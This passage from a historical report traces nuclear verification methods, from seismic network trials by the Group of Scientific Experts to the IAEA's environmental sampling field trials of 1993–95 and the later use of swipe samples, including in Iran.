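In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol to the treaty. The protocol allowed each side to use both on-site shock-wave measurements and seismic stations in the other's territory for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved ratification unanimously that September, 16 years after the treaty was signed.

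The experiment probably made this protocol easier to write, but it did not create the political will for one. The White House's statement on the day of the Nevada test, also in the Reagan Library, said the experiment was meant to help reach an agreement on verification, which both leaders already wanted. The Nevada readings did not change the American preference for CORRTEX, which suggests that the preference did not depend on the results. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow's main concern in the test-ban talks had become to avoid offending Washington, because it wanted agreements on other weapons.

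Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance for personal contact with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, said that working through the procedure step by step had built trust. Officials who have had to agree on practical details, such as where to drill and who may stand beside the hole, are likely to write a more workable protocol. Some researchers now propose joint experiments for AI verification.

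Scientists outside the two governments had already shown that in-country monitoring was possible. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and three temporary seismic stations were installed around the Kazakhstan test site. The next year members of Congress proposed 12 government stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the proposal while criticising seismologists for lacking Soviet data.

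### Britain's practice inspections

Intrusive inspections worried governments in other negotiations too. Around 1988 to 1990, during talks on a global ban on chemical weapons, British officials staged practice inspections at some of their own sensitive sites. The proposed treaty would let one government demand a short-notice inspection in another country, and the British wanted to know how much inspectors could check without learning unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, addresses this problem with managed access, under which a host may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers, or let inspectors pick a random sample of rooms to enter. Practice inspections at home can show a government what it needs to protect, but not whether a foreign inspector would be satisfied with what was left to see.

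### The Group of Scientific Experts

A worldwide ban needed a system that many countries could run together. After an expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce one. Console (2025) recalls this in *The GSE Story*, an account of the group they inspired, of which he was a member. The Geneva disarmament conference set up this Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976 to design an international seismic network. The group worked for 20 years, although formal negotiations on the treaty began only in 1994. Every report and procedure needed its members' unanimous agreement, and the group tried out its ideas in three large technical tests.

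The first, in 1984, was limited by the communications of the time. Analysts at each station measured when seismic waves arrived and how strong they were, then sent only these measurements by telex over the weather services' network. Anyone at another centre who wanted to re-examine the original signal had to request it separately.

The second test, in 1991, collected six weeks of data and involved 34 countries and 60 stations, according to the Conference on Disarmament. The group prepared for it with a communications experiment in late 1990 and a week-long trial with 24 countries. This time participants exchanged sections of the recorded waves as well as the measurements, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the data. Email worked better than telex. Using four centres was less successful because their results were very complex to reconcile. North and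 Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, report that one of the main conclusions was that a single centre would be preferable.

For the third test, the group therefore used one prototype centre, in Arlington, which had grown out of a computing facility that ARPA had funded. The end of the Cold War had also removed long-standing objections to sending continuous data in real time. After small trials from 1993, full operation began on 1 January 1995 with more than 50 stations, and about 60 countries eventually took part. The centre aimed to publish a list of seismic events within 48 hours of the end of each day.

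Running the system every day exposed faults that a six-week test could have missed:

- In October 1994, during the build-up, a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Kuril Islands exposed a scaling problem in the software that matched signals from different stations. The centre introduced a replacement in March 1996.
- A database failure in May 1995 left a week without any published list.
- Analysts rejected about half the events that the software proposed, and had to add about a tenth of those in the final list themselves.

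The centre also measured how much its results depended on who analysed the data. In May 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently, and their lists differed mainly in events near the system's detection limit. North and Stead worked for the contractor at the centre, but outside evidence supports their account of its performance. The International Seismological Centre, which compiles earthquake records, began finding fewer events that everyone else had missed. But most of the signals in all three tests came from natural earthquakes, so the tests are much better evidence of whether the network could find an event than of whether it could catch a state trying to hide one.

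Much of the trial system became part of the 1996 treaty. The treaty's seismic network has 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send it on request. The third test had used the same division, with 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations planned. The group also used the test to check technical specifications for the treaty's stations, and recommended continuing it until the new organisation could take over the work and its funding. The prototype centre had listed 99,212 events by 20 February 2000, when the CTBTO's centre in Vienna took over publication. Software transfer continued until early 2002.

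By 1996, seismology was the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies, largely because of the group's work, according to *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a paper from the Norwegian seismic research institute NORSAR. The prototype centre had only recently started to receive data from the other three technologies, and the detectors for radioactive xenon still needed years of work.

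## 1991 to 1995: The field trials of environmental sampling

The IAEA first used environmental sampling in Iraq in 1991 and decided only about four years later to make it part of ordinary safeguards, whereas the seismologists spent 20 years trying out their network before governments adopted it. Environmental sampling means collecting dust, soil, water or plants and analysing them for traces of nuclear activity. Government laboratories had already developed some of the techniques for national security purposes, so the IAEA did not have to wait for the basic research. It also had strong political support, because its inspectors had just learned how much they had missed.

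### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Until 1991 inspectors mostly kept accounts of nuclear material, a practice that the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) calls the "cornerstone" of safeguards. They measured the uranium and plutonium that a state had declared and checked that none was missing, but they did not check that the declaration was complete. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), the IAEA had assumed that national intelligence services would find any secret plants. Inspectors could not normally enter a building that was not on their list, even if it stood next to one they visited regularly.

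Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, yet it was developing uranium enrichment at some of the sites that were being inspected. The agreement that ended the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors the right to enter any suspected nuclear facility. They arrived within six weeks, but by then Iraq had removed much of the incriminating equipment and prepared innocent explanations for the rest. The inspectors therefore wiped surfaces and collected soil, plants and water. Their first eight inspections produced 464 such samples, including some of building materials, and 389 samples of nuclear material.

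The analysts found uranium that matched nothing Iraq had declared. Uranium has several isotopes, which are atoms of different mass, and only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in part of the material and leaves the rest depleted. Some of the Iraqi uranium was so depleted that only lasers or electromagnetic separation could have produced it, and no commercial plant used either. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb in electromagnetic machines called calutrons, but quickly replaced them because they wasted so much energy. Experts took some time to accept that Iraq had revived the method. After three inspections, the samples and other evidence left Iraqi officials little choice but to admit they had used it.

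Inspectors later recovered parts of the calutrons. Uranium on one part contained 0.06 per cent uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in nature. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that this well-known figure came from uranium on the machine's collector, not from environmental sampling.

Inspectors in Iraq also learned early how traces can mislead. A scientist from an American national laboratory had apparently carried particles from his workplace to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them. Some samples contained caesium from the Chernobyl accident. The concrete in one building contained 25 parts per million of natural uranium, close to the level in ore worth mining.

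In 1992, the IAEA began inspections to check North Korea's first declaration. Inspectors wiped the insides of glove boxes, sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The results did not match the declaration (van Moyland, 1996, *The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'*). The IAEA combined these results with other information and concluded that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent with the work it had done. It asked for a special inspection, which it can request when its normal access is not enough. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty.

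South Africa was more cooperative. It had given up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, and inspectors used the same techniques there as an extra check that it had accounted for all its nuclear material.

None of these inspections was ordinary. In Iraq a victorious coalition backed the inspectors, and in South Africa the government wanted to be believed. The IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which advises it on inspection methods, told the Board of Governors that environmental sampling needed further development and assessment. *IAEA monitoring field trials workshop*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge in Tennessee, traces the trials to this advice.

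### How the method works

All industrial processes lose some material. Fluids under pressure seep past seals, and moving a solid creates fine dust. Enrichment plants usually process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Any that escapes reacts with moisture in the air and settles as tiny solid particles. Air currents, people and equipment carry these particles into other rooms and out of the building. Good filters catch most of them, and washing a surface removes many, but some nearly always remain.

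A particle has the same isotope mixture as the material it came from. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235 almost everywhere on Earth, and fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent. A nuclear explosion requires at least 20 per cent, and an effective weapon needs much more. Because natural uranium varies so little, someone must have enriched the uranium in a highly enriched particle, though not necessarily where the inspector found the particle.

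Two rarer isotopes provide further clues. Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor without splitting. If inspectors find it at an enrichment plant, the plant has handled uranium recovered from used fuel, and whoever recovered that uranium probably separated plutonium too. Uranium-234 can indicate how the uranium was enriched, because calutrons and lasers separate it from uranium-235, while other methods enrich the two together.

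Plutonium is almost entirely man-made. A reactor produces plutonium-239 first, and some of this absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains. Weapon makers want little plutonium-240, so they take the fuel out early. The ratio of the two isotopes therefore helps analysts tell material made for weapons from the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. Part of the plutonium decays into americium, and the amount of americium in a particle shows roughly how long ago someone last purified the plutonium.

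Laboratories can examine a sample in two ways. In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve all or much of the sample and measure its average mixture of isotopes, usually with a mass spectrometer. This instrument gives the atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of light atoms more than those of heavy ones, so it can count each isotope separately.

In particle analysis, technicians pick out specks and measure them one at a time. The few that matter are hard to find among many thousands of dust particles. US Air Force laboratories attached the particles to clear plastic and put them in a reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium and plutonium atoms. The fragments left tracks in the plastic, and technicians looked for these under a microscope to find the right specks.

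An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a plant's operator declares that it has never enriched uranium above 5 per cent. An inspector's swipe picks up 1,000 uranium particles of equal size. Of these, 990 contain 4 per cent uranium-235 and 10 contain 90 per cent. Bulk analysis gives

(990 × 4% + 10 × 90%) ÷ 1,000 = 4.86%

which is consistent with the declaration. Particle analysis finds ten specks that contradict it. Leaving aside the rarer isotopes, each has nine atoms of uranium-235 for every atom of uranium-238. At the declared limit there would be one for every 19.

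Such measurements need very little material. With a sensitive mass spectrometer of the time, analysts could detect about 500,000 atoms of plutonium and work out the isotope mixture from about 500 million, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. A plutonium particle one thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly 10 billion atoms, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). Cost was the greater obstacle. Measuring one sample with the most accurate instrument in common use could cost several thousand dollars, two to five times as much as with a faster, less precise one, and particle analysis took far more labour than bulk analysis.

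### Twelve trials in eleven countries

In July 1993 the IAEA launched Programme 93+2, a review of how to make safeguards stronger and cheaper. The name referred to its two-year deadline, which was set because the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty would decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty. Besides environmental sampling, the programme covered wider declarations by states and access to more buildings. Inspectors collected the environmental samples from September 1993 to March 1995.

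The Office of Technology Assessment counted 12 trials in 11 countries, two of them in Japan. Five years after routine sampling began, Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski of the IAEA wrote in their review, *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, of trials "in and around 12 nuclear facilities". They probably counted each trial as one facility, but the Swedish trial alone covered five installations, so the total number of installations must have been higher.

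The hosts were Argentina, Australia, Hungary, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. All had invited the IAEA, which could publish results only with the host's approval. The table lists the trials with the clearest published results.

| Host and date | What inspectors sampled | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, September 1993 | Coastal water, sediment and living things at 30 places near five facilities | Radioactive products of reactors up to 20 km away |
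| South Africa, early 1994 | Surfaces, soil, plants and water at the closed Pelindaba enrichment plants | Uranium at every level from depleted to highly enriched |
| United States, March 1994 | The K-25 enrichment site at Oak Ridge and its surroundings | Unexpected plutonium |
| Australia, April 1994 | Surfaces at the Lucas Heights research laboratories | Traces of enrichment work that had ended 14 years earlier |
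| Argentina, May 1994 | Surfaces, soil, plants and a river at the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant | Uranium that matched the declared work |
| Hungary | River sediment, among other samples | Caesium of uncertain origin |
| Japan, two trials | Sea samples, among others | Limited results because the sea had diluted the traces |

Inspectors took most samples in the immediate surroundings of a nuclear facility. Inside buildings, they took swipe samples by wiping surfaces with clean cloth or paper. Outside, they gathered soil and vegetation, which can collect particles for weeks or years. They also filled bottles with water, pumped larger volumes through filters and dug up sediment. They did not take large air samples. A reactor or reprocessing plant may release gas in short puffs that drift with the wind, and detecting these reliably would require many stations and frequent visits.

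The inspectors sent all the samples to IAEA headquarters, where staff coded them so that outside laboratories could not tell where they came from. This protected the host states and kept analysts from knowing which result to expect. Laboratories in Australia, Canada, Finland, Hungary, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, along with the IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Host states could analyse parallel samples themselves.

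The organisers checked the results in two main ways. They divided some samples between laboratories, and Pellaud and Hooper report in *IAEA safeguards in the 1990s* that the laboratories' results agreed. They also compared samples from near a facility with samples from farther away. In Sweden, for example, a large filtered water sample from near a research centre contained a minute amount of plutonium from fuel that had spent a long time in a reactor. The centre was studying such fuel. In sediment from elsewhere on the coast, the only plutonium came from nuclear weapon tests.

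Neither Pellaud and Hooper nor the Office of Technology Assessment reported how often a laboratory found nuclear material in a sample known to be clean, so readers could not calculate the method's false-alarm rate from the published results. The IAEA later began mixing blank samples and samples containing known added material with the real ones, without telling the laboratories.

### Training at K-25

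In March 1994 the K-25 site at Oak Ridge, an American uranium enrichment plant, held a combined workshop and field trial, mainly to teach inspectors how to collect such small traces, which few of them had done before. *IAEA workshop and field trial at the Oak Ridge K-25 Site*, the site's technical report, describes classroom sessions on sampling surfaces, plants, soil, living things and water. The course also covered how to plan a sampling campaign and what laboratories it would require. After the classroom sessions, the inspectors split into three groups and collected samples in and around the site, and American government laboratories analysed the samples. About ten inspectors worked on the trials as a whole, and Oak Ridge trained most of them.

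Inspectors can learn to wipe a surface in a day or two, but keeping samples clean is harder. An inspector who digs up soil, for example, has to clean the trowel before using it again. Inspectors generally worked in pairs, one taking the sample while the other held the bag, and they could not change roles during the day. They also had to know where dust collects, record exactly where they took each sample and allow for the prevailing wind.

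The K-25 samples contained plutonium, which has no part in uranium enrichment, but the explanation was harmless. Many years earlier the plant had re-enriched uranium recovered from reactor fuel at Hanford, in Washington state, and that uranium carried traces of plutonium. The inspectors had not known this, so the trial accidentally tested whether sampling could reveal past work that nobody had told them about.

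### What the samples revealed

Something similar happened in Australia. A small programme to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium had closed 14 years before the trial, and its equipment was gone. Swipes inside the building still picked up low-enriched and depleted uranium. Some of it contained only 0.3 per cent uranium-235, which was below the lowest level Australia had declared. The programme's first tests had used uranium that was already depleted, so the waste was even more depleted. A method this sensitive will probably find many discrepancies that, like this one, are real but have a good explanation.

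In South Africa, the Pelindaba site had made both the highly enriched uranium for the country's weapons and low-enriched fuel for its power reactors. Swipes from the process area, from auxiliary rooms and from outside the buildings had much the same spread of enrichment levels. At a working plant, an inspector may therefore be able to learn what happened in a sensitive hall without entering it, which would let the operator keep more commercial secrets without weakening the check.

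The Argentine plant was a harder test of the measurements because it had enriched uranium to only 1.2 per cent, much closer to natural uranium than ordinary reactor fuel is. Particles from swipes, plants and soil still included depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium, consistent with what Argentina had declared.

The distance at which sampling worked depended on the type of plant:

- **Reprocessing plants**, where workers dissolve used fuel to extract plutonium, released the most varied traces. Vegetation 30 km from Dounreay in Scotland contained clear evidence of reprocessing. With an extremely sensitive instrument, analysts detected iodine from Dounreay and Sellafield, in north-west England, at Chalk River in Canada.
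- **Enrichment plants** left traces mainly on surfaces and in plants. Lichen and moss collected them well, while even large water samples rarely helped.
- **Reactors** were the hardest to detect. Most of the evidence came from water on the site itself, although inspectors in Sweden found cobalt-60, which forms when steel absorbs neutrons, up to 20 km away.

These distances are for large, legal plants. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a small secret reprocessing plant would probably not be detectable from as far away as Dounreay was.

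Some of the results remained unexplained. The Hungarian samples contained caesium, with more in the sediment downstream of a reactor than upstream. Leaking fuel could explain this, but the inspectors should then have found cobalt-60 too, and they did not. Uneven fallout from Chernobyl or poor sampling could also have produced the pattern. At another site, which the Office did not name, a single particle of uranium enriched to 30 per cent had no connection with any known activity, though a previous visitor may have brought it.

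That particle illustrates the false-alarm problem. In a country under suspicion, one speck of 30 per cent uranium might have caused a diplomatic crisis. Inspectors can take further samples to see whether it was an isolated find, but the wait for a second visit gives a guilty state time to clean up and keeps an innocent one under suspicion for longer.

Pellaud, the IAEA's head of safeguards, and Hooper, who ran its planning division, wrote that the sampling methods had proved effective in preventing samples from contaminating one another. After interviewing IAEA staff, the Office of Technology Assessment judged contamination the most probable explanation for most of the anomalies and reported that samples had become contaminated in the laboratories several times. The Office's account is more convincing because Pellaud and Hooper were presenting a proposal to the Board at the time, and the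 Office described specific failures that the IAEA had no reason to exaggerate.

They also reported that bulk analysis agreed with particle analysis, and suggested using it to screen samples before paying for the more expensive particle analysis. The Office found that the two methods agreed in direct comparisons of particle-rich samples. But at a plant that openly handles a lot of low-enriched uranium, a few highly enriched specks would barely change the average, as in the example above. Screening by bulk analysis would save money but could discard the most important samples, the ones containing those specks.

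### What the trials cost

The United States spent $6–8 million over three financial years to support the trials, or about $500,000 to $670,000 for each of the 12. The per-trial figure is only a rough guide, because the American money also paid for training and the total leaves out what the other countries' laboratories spent. The clean laboratory that the IAEA was building at Seibersdorf was expected to cost $3 million, half of it from the United States, plus about $2 million from the IAEA's regular budget for instruments.

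American laboratories also did much of the analysis. Lawrence Livermore examined more than 200 samples. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which had its own network of laboratories, handled most of the particle analysis, with a precision that few if any other countries could match. But a government accused on the basis of American measurements could dismiss them as biased. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that other states had to contribute money and expertise too, because the IAEA would lose credibility if sampling looked like an American operation.

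Routine sampling was expected to be much cheaper per visit. Inspectors could take swipes while they were at a plant for other reasons, and the IAEA could store some samples and analyse them only if a question arose. It also hoped to save on other work. For example, if sampling confirmed that a country was not reprocessing fuel, inspectors might not need to check its spent fuel every three months. The Office saw a risk that a state could build a reprocessing plant and leave it unused, and so free of traces, until it was ready to make weapons quickly.

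### What cooperative hosts could not test

Nobody in the trials was trying to hide anything, and the organisers staged no violations that the inspectors could have missed. The inspectors knew which plants they were visiting and, in most cases, were looking for work the state had already described. Most of the results therefore confirmed that known activities leave detectable traces.

The discoveries in Australia and at K-25 are the best evidence against this objection, because the inspectors found signs of work they had not known about. The Office of Technology Assessment relied on them to conclude that sampling could uncover unknown activities. But both discoveries involved legitimate work at sites where nobody had tried to remove the traces. If a state expects inspectors, it can install better filters, keep liquid waste inside the building and trap gases. It can also scatter misleading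 material, although that would probably provoke a wider search.

The Office thought a small, well-built enrichment plant making enough uranium for one or two bombs a year could be quite difficult to detect. It also used releases from Sellafield in 1991 to estimate what would escape each year from a small reprocessing plant that separated 8 kilograms of plutonium a year and controlled its emissions, such as 15 grams of technetium-99 and 2 milligrams of strontium-90. Sensitive instruments could measure such amounts in environmental samples, but only if the samples were taken in roughly the right place.

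IAEA staff believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's programme. They were probably right, because Iraq did secret work close to declared buildings. But Iraq might have done that work elsewhere if it had known that inspectors would take swipes. The Office argued that sampling would still have been worthwhile, since separate sites would have made the programme more expensive and perhaps easier to find by other means.

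The Secretariat was more confident about sampling than the Office was. Pellaud and Hooper called it "a powerful tool" for confirming declared activities or detecting undeclared ones. The Office agreed that sampling would greatly improve the search for undeclared work at declared sites, but said that it was "not a panacea" and recommended more trials aimed at finding secret sites. The two judgements were not fully independent. Although the Office was a separate institution serving the American Congress, much of its information about the trials came from IAEA staff and American laboratories. The trials gave good support for using swipes inside known facilities but very little for searching a whole country.

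### The Board's decision in 1995

The proposals reached the Board of Governors at its meeting of 27–30 March 1995, just as the last trials were ending. The Board endorsed their general direction and asked the Secretariat for specific plans. It also divided the measures into Part I, which the IAEA could carry out under its existing agreements with states, and Part II, which would require new legal authority. In May the conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty backed the programme. In June, 21 months after the first samples were taken in Sweden, the Board approved Part I, including environmental sampling.

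The existing authority came from comprehensive safeguards agreements, under which a state accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. Kuhn and colleagues explain that inspectors could take samples only where these agreements already gave them access, during inspections or visits to check a plant's design. The Secretariat argued that a cloth was just another instrument inspectors could use in a room they were already entitled to enter. India, Israel and Pakistan had no such agreements, so the decision did not apply to them.

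Part II would let inspectors take samples in other buildings on nuclear sites, in research laboratories that held no nuclear material, and elsewhere in a state's territory. Governments negotiated these powers in a special committee, which 65 states attended when it first met in July 1996. Germany and Japan led the resistance, according to van Moyland. Companies feared for their research secrets, and Germany argued that some of the proposed access would conflict with its constitutional rules on searching private property. The resulting Model Additional Protocol of May 1997 left the Board to decide later on wide-area sampling, a search over large regions without a particular suspect site.

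In June 1995, the Board approved sampling in the places where the trials had tested it best. The approval did not cover the places where a state that knew about the method would be most likely to hide something.

Other objections concerned the results. Sampling can detect plutonium at levels far too low to harm anyone, but the discovery could still alarm people living near a plant, especially if its operator had claimed that nothing escaped. Particles may also reveal how a company runs its enrichment process. Iran raised concerns about confidentiality when samples went abroad for analysis. The IAEA responded by continuing to code the samples so that the laboratories would not know whose they were.

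The IAEA decided to begin with swipes at enrichment plants and at facilities with hot cells, which are heavily shielded rooms where workers handle very radioactive material by remote control. A state could produce material for a bomb at these sites, either by enriching uranium further than it had declared or by separating plutonium from used fuel, and both activities leave distinctive isotopes. Swipes were the practical choice because they are small, an inspector can take several from the same spot, and makers can choose cloth that contains hardly any uranium. A kilogram of soil from outside the fence is bulkier and may contain a much weaker trace.

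Sample collection was due to begin in January 1996, but explaining the new practice to plant operators took longer than approving it. In late 1995, months after the Board's decision, there was confusion at a Canadian facility over whether and how inspectors would take samples from its hot cells. Van Moyland blamed poor communication between the IAEA, governments and operators.

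## Since 1996: Swipe sampling becomes routine and wide-area sampling does not

The IAEA began collecting swipe samples in January 1996, about seven months after the Board's decision. By mid-2001 inspectors had taken about 2,000 at 104 facilities, according to Kuhn and colleagues. Wide-area sampling is meant to find secret plants far from any known site. It entered the IAEA's legal texts in 1997, but the Board appears never to have approved its use.

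### The laboratory, the kits and the network

The IAEA broke ground for its Clean Laboratory at Seibersdorf in October 1994, eight months before the Board gave its approval, and finished building it in December 1995. Most of the money was due to come from the United States and the IAEA's regular budget. If the Board had refused, the laboratory would still have been useful for analysing environmental samples from Iraq, which inspectors continued to collect until 1998.

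The clean rooms are "Class 100", meaning that a cubic foot of air holds no more than 100 particles at least half a thousandth of a millimetre across. Ordinary room air can hold hundreds of thousands. Technicians make the sampling kits in the same conditions and check that the cloths carry no traces of nuclear material before use. A standard kit normally has seven cotton swipes in separate bags, two pairs of clean-room gloves, outer bags, labels, a pen and a form with instructions. It also includes a control swipe, which can reveal contamination that did not come from the surface being sampled. Inspectors keep the kit with them before and after sampling so that nobody can tamper with it.

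By June 1997 the IAEA had its own course for inspectors and had trained more than 90 people, nine of them from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, by Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, reported that three more courses would follow that year.

The IAEA Bulletin gave three reasons for building a network of national laboratories: the IAEA could not afford some of the methods, it needed help when many samples arrived at once, and it wanted separate measurements of the same sample. By early 1997 the IAEA had certified laboratories in four countries. A wider network also reduced reliance on American laboratories.

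Certification can take years. The US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/Safeguards Analytical Laboratory* (2009), a leaked diplomatic cable, reported that Brazil and China had begun to qualify laboratories for environmental samples more than five years earlier and had not finished. The IAEA Bulletin (2016) listed network laboratories in nine countries, including Brazil but not China. The cable's plans for expanding the network assumed that member states would continue to subsidise the analyses. The IAEA therefore pays less than the full cost of the analyses and depends on governments to keep some very specialised laboratories open.

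### From a swipe to a conclusion

At each site, the IAEA first established a baseline, a record of the traces left by the site's known work. Inspectors wiped the places most likely to hold traces of past and current operations. By June 1997 they had sampled about 700 points in more than 45 enrichment plants and hot-cell complexes. Routine inspections began to include sampling in 1998, once there were baselines to compare new results with.

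A sample travels to Seibersdorf under seal, and staff code it as they did in the trials. Technicians then measure its gamma rays without opening the bag. This shows how radioactive the sample is and can reveal something about its history. Cerium-144, for example, loses half its activity in about 285 days. If an operator says a hot cell has been idle for ten years, only about one seven-thousandth of the original cerium-144 should remain, so a strong cerium signal would be inconsistent with that claim. Technicians then use X-rays to estimate the amount of uranium, which helps staff decide how to handle the sample and which analyses to request.

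Some samples go for bulk analysis and others for particle analysis, often in more than one laboratory. A common instrument for particle analysis is the secondary ion mass spectrometer. It fires a beam of charged atoms at the particles to knock out uranium atoms, then separates those atoms by mass. One automated run may cover more than 200 small areas and several thousand uranium particles. Software then compares the counts of uranium-235 and uranium-238 in each particle.

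Counting errors make the most extreme readings difficult to judge. If the instrument counts 100 atoms of uranium-235, the typical random error is √100, or 10 atoms (10 per cent). A particle enriched to 4.8 per cent could therefore easily be measured at 5.2 per cent, above a declared limit of 5. Among several thousand particles, a few such readings are almost certain, even at a plant that stays within its limit. An analyst has to check whether a reading exceeds the limit by more than chance would explain, or measure that particle for longer.

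The IAEA hides test samples among the real ones to measure how often its laboratories make mistakes, but it needs many test samples to establish that an error rate is low. To be 95 per cent confident that a laboratory finds material in fewer than 1 per cent of clean samples, the IAEA would need about 300 blanks without a single error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In 2002 inspectors were taking several hundred real samples a year across the whole system, so testing even one laboratory this strictly would have required about as many blanks as a year's real samples.

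The measurements are fairly quick. Gamma screening takes up to 24 hours, and an automated search with an electron microscope takes four to six. Most of the delay probably comes from shipping, waiting for an instrument, preparing the sample chemically and checking surprising results.

IAEA staff compare the results with what the state has declared. If the two disagree, they can measure the sample again, test a stored part of it, take new swipes or ask the operator for an explanation. For the baseline samples, they also wrote a report on each plant, discussed it with the government and revised it if the government supplied relevant information. These exchanges let an innocent state explain an anomaly before it is accused of anything, but they also show a guilty state what the inspectors have found.

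### Changes after the first five years

Inspectors at first took many samples from single points. With experience, they switched to mostly composite samples, each gathered from a larger area, which left fewer samples to analyse. Kuhn and colleagues said this did not reduce the chance of detecting nuclear work. That is plausible for particle analysis, which can pick out one unusual speck from a mixture, but a composite shows less precisely where in the room the speck was.

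Suggestions from a plant operator led to another change. The first tool for sampling inside hot cells was large, needed a lot of lead shielding for shipment and did not fit the pneumatic tubes that many facilities use to move small items. The IAEA then designed a smaller kit, with cellulose wipes and plastic bottles that fit the tubes. By 2001 inspectors had used it successfully in every hot-cell facility they had sampled since its introduction. A laboratory test could easily have missed these problems, because the original tool could collect dust.

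The IAEA also had to move its results from a simple office database to a larger system, which came into operation in early 2000. Kuhn and colleagues wrote that the work had "proven a challenge". Meanwhile, inspectors had begun to use the wider access allowed by the Additional Protocol, taking the first sample under it in April 1998.

### Iran's imported centrifuges

In 2003 swipe samples became central to a major international dispute. Iran was building enrichment plants at Natanz, and inspectors took swipes at the pilot plant before its operators had introduced any uranium. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium, although Iran had declared no enrichment. Iranian officials said the particles had come on centrifuge parts bought abroad, though they had earlier described the programme as Iran's own work.

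Inspectors also wanted to sample Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran did not allow this until August, after it had substantially altered the building. The swipes still picked up highly enriched and low-enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas, which it should have declared. Kalaye showed that swipes could reveal what had happened in a building even after it was altered. The field trials had not provided this kind of evidence because their hosts had not tried to remove traces.

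The explanation about imported parts was harder to check, because a particle's isotopes do not show who enriched it or where. If the contamination had come from the supplier, the supplier's own equipment should have carried similar particles. The parts had come through the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, and in 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some centrifuge components to swipe. That September the IAEA's Director General reported to the Board that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium had come from. The results did not establish where all the particles had come from, particularly the low-enriched ones.

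The samples correctly showed that Iran's declarations were incomplete, and following them up helped expose both the foreign purchases and the secret tests. But the first particles did not prove that Iran was making bomb-grade uranium, and it probably was not. Checking the particles' origin took about two years and depended on Pakistan, which had its own reasons for secrecy. A more accurate measurement could have made the comparison with Pakistan's components more exact, but inspectors would still have needed the components.

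### Large-geometry mass spectrometry

The IAEA later obtained a large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer, which measures particles more accurately than an ordinary one. An ordinary instrument can fail to distinguish a uranium atom from a molecule of nearly the same mass, such as lead-208 joined to aluminium-27, which weighs almost as much as uranium-235. This can distort the enrichment that analysts calculate, and it matters even more for uranium-234 and uranium-236, which are rarer and give weaker signals. The large-geometry instrument has a bigger magnet and a longer flight path, so it can separate the atoms from the molecules while still collecting enough uranium to measure.

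Japan paid for the instrument. According to the US Mission in Vienna, the IAEA had ordered it by December 2009 for €3.6 million (then about $5.3 million) and expected delivery a year later. Not adjusted for inflation, its price was higher than the expected cost of the original Clean Laboratory building. The instrument also required an extension to the laboratory. The IAEA's *A New Era For Safeguards* lists Austria, the Czech Republic, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain and the United States as donors for the extension.

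The Director General opened the extension in September 2011. In his speech, published by the IAEA, he said the new instrument "greatly improves" the agency's ability to analyse samples independently and made it a leader in particle analysis. He was speaking at a ceremony for donors and gave no comparison of error rates, but the IAEA did become more independent, because it could now make some of its most sensitive measurements in its own building instead of relying on a member state's laboratory.

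Donors were slower to pay for other parts of the site. By the end of 2009 the extension and its instrument were fully funded, but the IAEA still lacked $39 million of the $62 million it needed for the whole laboratory upgrade. Most of the missing money was for a new building for measuring nuclear material itself. Money for the security fence had also run out after three sides were built. American diplomats doubted that the IAEA could manage the construction without an outside project manager, which suggests that adopting a method may require skills unrelated to science.

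The IAEA reported that by 2016 laboratories could detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. The number of people who can interpret the results may now limit the method more than sensitivity does. Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards* that the number of samples collected each year had been growing steadily, and that the quantity and variety of data had become a challenge for analysts.

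### Searching a whole country

Swipe sampling depends on inspectors knowing which building to enter. For wide-area sampling, they would instead collect samples of air, water, soil or vegetation across a region of perhaps several hundred thousand square kilometres.

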